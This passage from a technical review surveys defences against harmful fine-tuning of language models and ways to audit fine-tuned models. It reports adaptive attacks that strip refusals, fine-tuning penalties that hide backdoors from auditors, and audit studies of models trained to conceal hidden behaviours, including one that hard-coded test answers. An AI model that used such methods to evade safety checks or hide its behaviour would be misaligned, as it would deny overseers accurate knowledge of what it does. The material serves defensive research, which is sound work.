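The other methods need the weights, and steering and CWAC need the activations too. Peng's group concludes that CWAC applies only to open models. That restriction holds for customers and outside researchers, but a company that sells fine-tuning of its own closed model has full access to it. Safe LoRA also needs the pretrained weights, which perhaps only the original developer has.

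### Choosing settings before seeing the task

A provider has to set the strength of a penalty or of steering before it knows what a customer wants to teach the model. Kaczér's group tried five strengths of the KL penalty on each of four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for two of those datasets. Answers in the same field as the training data measure how much of the trained behavior the model learned.

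| KL strength | Insecure code: general | Insecure code: same field | Bad medical advice: general | Bad medical advice: same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

For insecure code, a penalty strength of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and hardly affected what the model learned. The same strength left half of the misalignment from medical advice. Raising it to 0.1 fixed that, but would have halved what the model learned from the code. The penalty competes with the loss on the customer's data, and how strongly that loss changes the model depends on how far the task is from what the starting model already does.

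Trying all five strengths for every customer would solve this, but it would take four extra training runs per job. For the provider with 1,000 jobs, that is about 5,300 GPU-hours, more than any defence in the earlier table uses. Someone would also have to test every version for safety and performance on the customer's task. A provider is more likely to choose one strength in advance and accept that it will be wrong for some customers.

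Some methods have several such settings. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) used the constraint that Qi and Panda's group proposed on an answer's opening tokens, with a strength of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next few and 0.1 for the rest. For Lisa, the candidate penalties ranged from 0.01 to 1. Peng's group warns that training CWAC's autoencoder also takes careful tuning.

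Other methods are less sensitive to a poor choice of setting. When Kaczér's group raised the share of selected safe examples from 5% to 50%, broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.3–1.5% to about 0.2% or less on all four datasets. The model still learned the narrow behavior about as well, so adding too many examples mainly wastes computation. When SafeGrad was used to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on a sentiment task, raising the weight on the safety gradient from 0.5 to 100 lowered attack success only from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

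## Which interventions survive an attacker who knows about them?

Most defenses that researchers have tested against informed attackers have failed. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has given the most durable protection so far, but it does little to prevent other kinds of bad behavior. Researchers seem never to have tested several promising methods, including preventative steering, against such attackers.

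An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and plans around it. Lee and colleagues point out that in earlier work on inputs designed to fool neural networks, defences that had looked sound failed once the attacker knew about them. For a defence D, an experiment can measure only the left side of

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{tested}}} \text{ASR}(a, D) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a, D),$$

where A is the set of all attacks within the attacker's means and ASR is the attack success rate. A defence that fails one test has clearly failed, while a defence that passes has withstood only the attacks that somebody tried.

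An attacker's options depend on their access. A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service controls only the data, while someone who holds the weights can drop every defence except those the developer built in before release. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also describe attackers who publish a harmful adapter for others to download. Users of the adapter have the weight update but not the data used to train it, so they can only test or repair the model.

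### Harm that no single example shows

Screening examples one by one cannot catch harm that no single example shows. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with attacks in which every training example, and every later exchange with the model, was harmless by itself, so a better content filter wouldn't help. Gradient and activation scores use information from inside the model, but they are also calculated for each example separately, and many effects too small to cross a cut-off could still add up.

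A provider can instead examine the whole fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model access to the training data, the starting model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate the job's risk from 0 to 10. They tested this auditor on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, using OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. Many of the attacked models looked fairly safe when tested with standard safety questions. The auditor did better when it could read the training data first and choose its questions accordingly.

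With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the attacks and raised one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, it caught only 6.2%. A version with fewer tools that combined ten separate audits caught 49.4% without a false alarm, which looks like a better basis for a real service.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a burden if attacks were rare. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would catch five or six and flag about 100 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. Some alarms on harmless data were reasonable, though, because the auditor had detected that the training weakened the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed.

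A customer also can't remove safe examples that the provider mixes in. But the main experiments with added examples and inoculation used fixed datasets, so they didn't test a customer who had planned around the defence. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only under particular prompts, which suggests that such a customer would have a weakness to exploit.

### Repairing the weight update

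Defences that act on the weights can fail even when the customer cannot switch them off. Freezing the lower layers didn't preserve refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and SaLoRA failed when 5% of the data was harmful, even without any planning by the attacker.

In a second study, Lee and colleagues tested a repair that a defender applies after training, without seeing the attacker's data. Any weight update can be written as a sum of separate directions, ordered from largest to smallest. With LoRA of rank 16, there are at most 16:

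$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{16} \ge 0.$$

The repair deletes the two largest terms from the update to each matrix, so it assumes that most of the harm lies in a few large directions. If an update had only four non-zero terms, with sizes 5, 4, 1 and 1, the first two would hold 41/43 of the squared size, or 95%. For short attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the two largest terms actually held about 69%.

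This assumption held for short training runs that changed only the attention matrices. In four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the repair brought refusals of harmful requests back to 76–100% wherever the attack had succeeded. Removing two random directions never restored more than 26%. That control is rather weak because two random directions out of 16 hold, on average, only an eighth of the update's squared size, so the repair also shrank the update much more than the control did.

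The repair was weaker under ordinary training settings that many harmless customers use. The starting Llama model refused 96% of harmful requests, and the repaired one refused about 95% after a short run that trained only the attention weights. Its refusal rate fell to 71% when LoRA covered all seven weight matrices in each layer, and to 34% when this wider training also ran for eight passes instead of three.

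After an attack by someone who knew about the repair, the repaired model refused no harmful requests and gave unsafe answers to 94–98% of them.

Lee's group also tested a projection like Safe LoRA's on the same model. As a control, they kept the direction of each update but shrank it to the size that the projection had left:

$$\Delta W_{\text{control}} = \frac{\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}\,\Delta W,$$

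where C is the projection. The table gives the refusal rate after each treatment. Both adaptive attackers had planned around the removal of the two largest directions.

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Two largest directions removed | Projection | Shrinking by the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention matrices, 3 passes | about 95% | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Ordinary, all seven matrices, 5 passes | 26–66% | 88–96% | 48–78% |
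| Adaptive attacker A | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Adaptive attacker B | 72–94% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The projection was clearly a better defense against ordinary attacks than simply shrinking the update. It was no better against the adaptive attackers, so its choice of direction added no measurable protection there.

The high refusal rates in the last two rows also don't show that Safe LoRA resists adaptive attackers, since neither attacker planned for a projection. The projection left only 8% to 17% of the update's size, which might remove much of what a customer paid for. At a gentler setting that left 28% to 79% of it, refusal rates after the ordinary attacks reached at most 4%.

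### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues draw five checks from these failures. They wrote the checks for defences that protect or repair a particular part of a model, but most would suit any defence.

1. **Tell the attacker about the defence.** Both layer freezing and the two-direction repair had seemed promising, and refusals fell to zero once the attacker could plan around them.
2. **Report the range in which the defence works.** Freezing protected Llama against five harmful examples and failed against 100, so either result alone would be misleading.
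3. **Test harmless requests too.** One repair to the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model brought refusals of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts. The starting model had refused none of them.
4. **Compare the defence with a simple control of the same strength.** Without the shrinking control, the projection's success against the adaptive attackers would have looked like evidence for its choice of direction.
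5. **Give the defender a way to notice failure.** A defender who relies on a repair needs to know when it hasn't worked.

Finally, the group built a detector that measures how evenly an update is spread over its directions. They set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tuning runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms. It flagged only 3 of the 14 updates on which the two-direction repair had failed. All three came from the adaptive attacker, who had deliberately evaded the repair, while ten of the eleven misses were ordinary fine-tuning runs.

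### Steering remains mostly untested

There appear to be no published adaptive tests of preventative steering, concept ablation or the penalty on a model's final activations. Each vector covers one trait, so a customer who knew which traits the provider had covered might try to teach the model a different one.

Lee and colleagues tried several activation repairs but didn't test them against an adaptive attacker. The results were uneven even without one. Adding the starting model's refusal direction back into the attacked Llama raised refusals to 37% at best.

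There is more evidence about defences that train a change in the activations into the weights before release. Circuit breaking, for example, changes the direction of a model's activations on harmful text and leaves its activations on other text alone. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked five published versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with built-in defences, several of them of this kind. An extension of circuit breaking had a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. The group searched for damaging settings but didn't design attacks around each defence, so an adaptive attacker might do more damage.

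In the same study, size alone didn't protect models. Undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 and 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, slightly higher than those of their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a safeguard hard to remove even for someone who holds the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, fine-tunes a copy of it as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. The developer then changes the original weights so that the same attack would do less, and repeats this with other attacks. TAR minimises

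$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where a(θ) is the model after simulated attack a, the first loss is high if the attacked copy is unsafe, and the second preserves ordinary abilities. Tracing how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take too much computation. The method instead computes the gradient on the copy and applies it to the original weights.

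How long TAR's protection lasted depended on the choice of loss. When the loss only made dangerous text less likely, the model resisted the first few steps of a simulated attack and then stopped resisting. Training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about each token of that text made the resistance last throughout the attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. TAR did less well in the later *TamperBench* tests, where it lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, to about 0.76. Before any attack, the TAR-defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

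TAR isn't unusual in this respect. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but in tests by other groups the best defences resisted only several hundred. Attackers may not need to fine-tune at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports raising attack success against safeguarded open models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without further training.

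### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data to keep models from learning it. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the documents. In one version they discarded all of these, and in another they used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones during the final phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

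They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the removed topics and tested them with questions on those topics. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Filtering didn't measurably reduce general abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, so the protection should also survive harmless fine-tuning by many customers.

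Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle, since one of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good data would be harder than paying for the computation, and note that the dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge withstands fine-tuning attacks longer than one trained to refuse, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. A model that refuses usually still contains the answer, and a small change to how it begins its replies can be enough to make it give that answer. This change carries over between topics, so ten harmful examples can be enough to weaken refusals in general. An attacker who has to restore missing facts gets little of this benefit, because training a model on one virus's properties teaches it little about another's.

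### How much longer does ignorance last?

Whether an intervention survives an informed attacker depends heavily on what researchers measure. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical 20% of the pretraining data. It then measured how many tokens of medical text the filtered model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

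They also tested active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, their method takes one step that makes some of the removed documents less likely. In its simplest form, this step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{medical}}(\theta),$$

where η is the learning rate and c sets the strength. The plus sign makes the loss on medical text rise instead of fall. The table gives the number of tokens needed, in millions. Unlearning here means a method called RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on medical text after pretraining.

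| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, the attack took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression hardly affected predictions of general text, though the model did somewhat worse on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine. The advantage grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi used different settings for the largest model, which is still far smaller than a frontier model.

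By this measure, 0.1 million tokens undid document filtering. At the batch size O'Brien's group used, that is about three steps rather than 10,000. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can probably improve its average prediction of medical text quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style, while answering exam questions takes particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, and more of it probably survives a filter. But "resists 300 million tokens" describes results on only one set of questions. Even suppression lasted for only about 0.01% as many tokens as the model saw in pretraining.

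Other recent work also supports intervening during pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge in a 1.8-billion-parameter model after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after whole documents were filtered. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network, and found that undoing it took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering.

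### What ignorance cannot prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien's filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content in general. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small subset of documents but can develop a tendency without any precise knowledge. If they are right,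 filtering can do little to prevent emergent misalignment, or the loss of refusals on subjects the model still knows about.

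## Which interventions can be audited and understood?

An outsider can fairly easily check that a provider froze part of a model or filtered its training data, if the provider discloses enough to repeat the check. Verifying that the model stayed safe is much harder. In one test, an automated auditor with access to the training data and the models from before and after fine-tuning caught only about half of the malicious fine-tuning jobs. It is harder still to understand what a defence changed and why that helped.

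The table assumes that the outsider can run the adapted model.

| Defence | What the provider must disclose | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Original data, scoring model, reference answers, cut-off | Which examples the filter removed, and whether a rerun removes the same ones | Why an example scored high, and whether the model really trained on the rest |
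| Added safety examples | The examples and their share of the data | Their content and quality | Misbehavior that appears only with prompts like the task data |
| Inoculation prompt | Exact wording | Whether restoring the prompt brings the behavior back | Which other prompts also bring it back |
| Freezing | Starting and adapted weights | Whether the frozen weights are identical | Whether the other layers learned to bypass them |
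| Distance or KL penalty | Starting and adapted weights | How far the weights or predictions moved | The penalty's strength, or whether there was one |
| Projection | Both sets of weights, and the projection or the means to rebuild it | How much of the update lies outside the allowed directions | Whether those directions matter for safety |
| Steering while answering | Vector, layer, strength | Behavior with steering on and off | What else the vector contains |
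| Preventative steering | Vector, layer, strength, training data and settings | Whether a repeat of the training gives similar results | How the vector shaped the final weights |

### Checking that the provider applied the defence

Reddy and colleagues published SafeTulu with a web tool that lets anyone change how much of Tulu 3 the filter removes, or apply the filter only to certain subsets. A company that fine-tunes on medical records or customer complaints could rarely publish its data this way, and would probably have to let an auditor inspect it privately.

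Even a complete list of training data doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on that data. An auditor could repeat the training, but a different random seed can produce a noticeably different model.

The score also doesn't show why the filter removed an example. Reddy's group needed a separate analysis to notice that it tended to remove things like crashed Python programs.

Freezing layers allows the most exact check. The auditor subtracts the starting weights from the adapted ones, and the difference should be zero everywhere in the frozen layers. In the Llama model that Lee and colleagues attacked, the frozen layers were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, yet the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

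An auditor can check a projection by measuring the part of the update that the projection should have removed. Checking Safe LoRA this way requires the pretrained weights. Checking methods that derive their protected region from harmful prompts also requires those prompts, since different prompts can lead to different regions.

The strength of a penalty is impossible to read from the weights alone. Suppose the task would move one weight from 0 to 0.04, and the loss with a distance penalty is

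$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - 0.04)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2.$$

With the penalty set to λ = 1, training settles at a distance of 0.02. A run with no penalty that stops halfway also ends at 0.02, so an auditor who measures the distance can't tell whether the penalty or early stopping kept it small.

A steering vector applied while the model answers is a separate component, so an auditor with a copy of the model can ask it the same questions with the vector on and off. Users of a hosted service can't do this or see whether the provider has left the steering on.

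*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) describes a statistical test that might help auditors check whether a hosted model departs from the advertised one, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 6%. The auditor must have the advertised model and know what the provider might gain by changing it, such as longer answers that cost the customer more.

Preventative steering leaves no such component, because the provider removes the vector after training. If a provider instead installs a vector permanently as a bias, as Zhu and colleagues suggested for SafetyLock, an auditor can recover it by comparing the weights before and after.

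Disclosure can also weaken a defence. Dubiński and colleagues found that restoring an inoculation prompt could bring back the behavior it was meant to suppress, so publishing the prompt might give users a trigger. A malicious customer who saw a list of the traits that steering covers would likewise know which ones to avoid. A provider may therefore prefer to share these details only with a trusted auditor.

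### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who can't see the training data can look for traces of it by comparing the adapted model with the starting model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

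$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{adapted}}(x) - h_j^{\text{start}}(x)\big].$$

Here x is a text and j is a token position. The researchers translated each difference into a list of related tokens. They also added each difference to the adapted model's activations, which exaggerated what the model had learned. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", even though the web texts were unrelated to cakes.

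They tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including six trained on data that causes emergent misalignment. An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and some of the exaggerated answers, and could send five prompts to the two models. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The GPT-5 agent with the extra information was less successful at identifying details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

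These models were unusually easy to interpret because all of a model's training examples shared a theme, so it could lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of the two, no agent could reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing in safety examples might therefore make it harder to see what else a customer's data taught the model, although Minder's group only tested mixing in web text.

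*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the models' outputs. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

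Kocher's group also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had given the model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and had then trained it to hide those beliefs. The top tokens, which included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the beliefs. But Kocher's group already knew the beliefs when it matched them to the tokens. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out that the model believes reward models prefer recipes that contain it.

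#### When a penalty hides the evidence

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods based on weights, activations and outputs for finding backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best method takes the largest directions in the weight update and estimates which tokens each direction makes more likely. For example, if a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that pointed to the backdoor ranked in the top ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result isn't a detection rate.

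Some of the backdoored models were trained with a penalty that kept them close to the starting model on ordinary prompts. This hid the backdoors from the activation and output comparisons, but comparing the weights still detected them. Other changes hid the backdoors from the weight comparison, and no single method worked against every evasion. The penalty resembles the KL penalty that defenders use to preserve safety, so a provider using that defence might also erase some of the evidence an auditor needs.

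The study included a control model for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false, because the same signs appeared in the controls. An auditor who compares a suspect model only with the starting model can easily mistake ordinary learning for a backdoor.

#### Scoring the whole update

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ask a narrower question, whether the training taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Their method, TRACE, needs neither the training data nor any answers from the model. The auditor fine-tunes copies of the starting model on harmful answers, refusals and ordinary tasks, then averages the resulting updates into a harmful reference $\mu_C$ and a non-harmful one $\mu_N$. TRACE fits the suspect update as a mixture of the two and computes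 the harmful share:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}.$$

If the fitted amounts are 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful examples, but 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning with an average AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the setting. When only 5% of the training data was harmful, the AUC was 0.995.

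An auditor would still have to choose a cut-off, and the scale of the scores varies with the starting model and training settings. TRACE also did worse than chance on backdoored models (0.23). Adding examples of the same kind of backdoor to the references raised this to 0.72, so the auditor needs some idea of what the attacker did.

The score also doesn't reveal a general "harm direction". In three of the four models, the harmful direction found with LoRA was almost perpendicular to the one found with full training.

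### What auditing agents need to see

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built did far better with some kinds of access than with others.

| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions, and a safety test it could adapt | 47.7% |
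| All tools | 56.2% |

The training data was useful because some of the attacked models misbehaved only when a request took a particular form. In one case the agent learned a cipher from three training examples, used it to ask a harmful question and decoded the answer. A provider that withholds the training data therefore denies an outside auditor some of the most useful evidence.

An auditor may also have to work without the training data or the starting model. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An agent then had ten guesses at each model's behavior. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which had a second model write many openings for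 the tested model to continue. Because every model had a hidden behavior, the study could not measure a false-alarm rate.

Tools that read or changed the activations did worse than the best prompting tools, partly because the agent didn't always follow up on the clues. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The activation tools helped somewhat with models trained on documents describing the behavior, which also made up most of Minder's test. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

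Outsiders may be able to check for some specific problems with much less access. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for a task on which someone has trained the model to give biased answers. It needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens from both models, but the auditor must start with a list of tasks that includes the affected task.

### What does a named direction explain?

A steering vector's name reflects how researchers found it and may be a poor guide to what it does. Tang and colleagues found that a hallucination vector changed refusals much more than hallucination. An auditor who checked only that the provider had used the right vector would miss the change in refusals.

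Features found by comparing two models can mislead in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears only in a fine-tuned model. Its presence doesn't show that the model uses it. The feature may not be new either, because fine-tuning can rotate an existing direction until it looks like a different one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that some apparent differences between models come partly from how researchers train the dictionary of features.

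Changing a feature and observing the model's behavior gives better evidence. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trained a shared dictionary on the activations of a starting model and its fine-tuned version, with an extra loss that favored features explaining the difference. It did this for ten fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and steered each with the three features most specific to that model. In all ten, it found features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behavior. This shows that a feature can cause the behavior, but other features may cause it too.

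A model can also retain a feature that it no longer acts on. The classifier that Lee's group trained on the starting Llama model still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the attacked models, with an AUC of 0.89 to nearly 1.00, even where refusals had disappeared. An auditor who found this distinction intact could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried having fine-tuned models describe how they had changed. They made 4,660 small weight updates, each teaching a model to bring up a particular topic when it saw a secret phrase. They then trained one LoRA adapter that could be added to any of these models to make it name its topic. On 100 new updates, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 in one test, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained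 to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarising news stories a model had learned, and vice versa, so an auditor would have to know what kind of change to look for before training the adapter.
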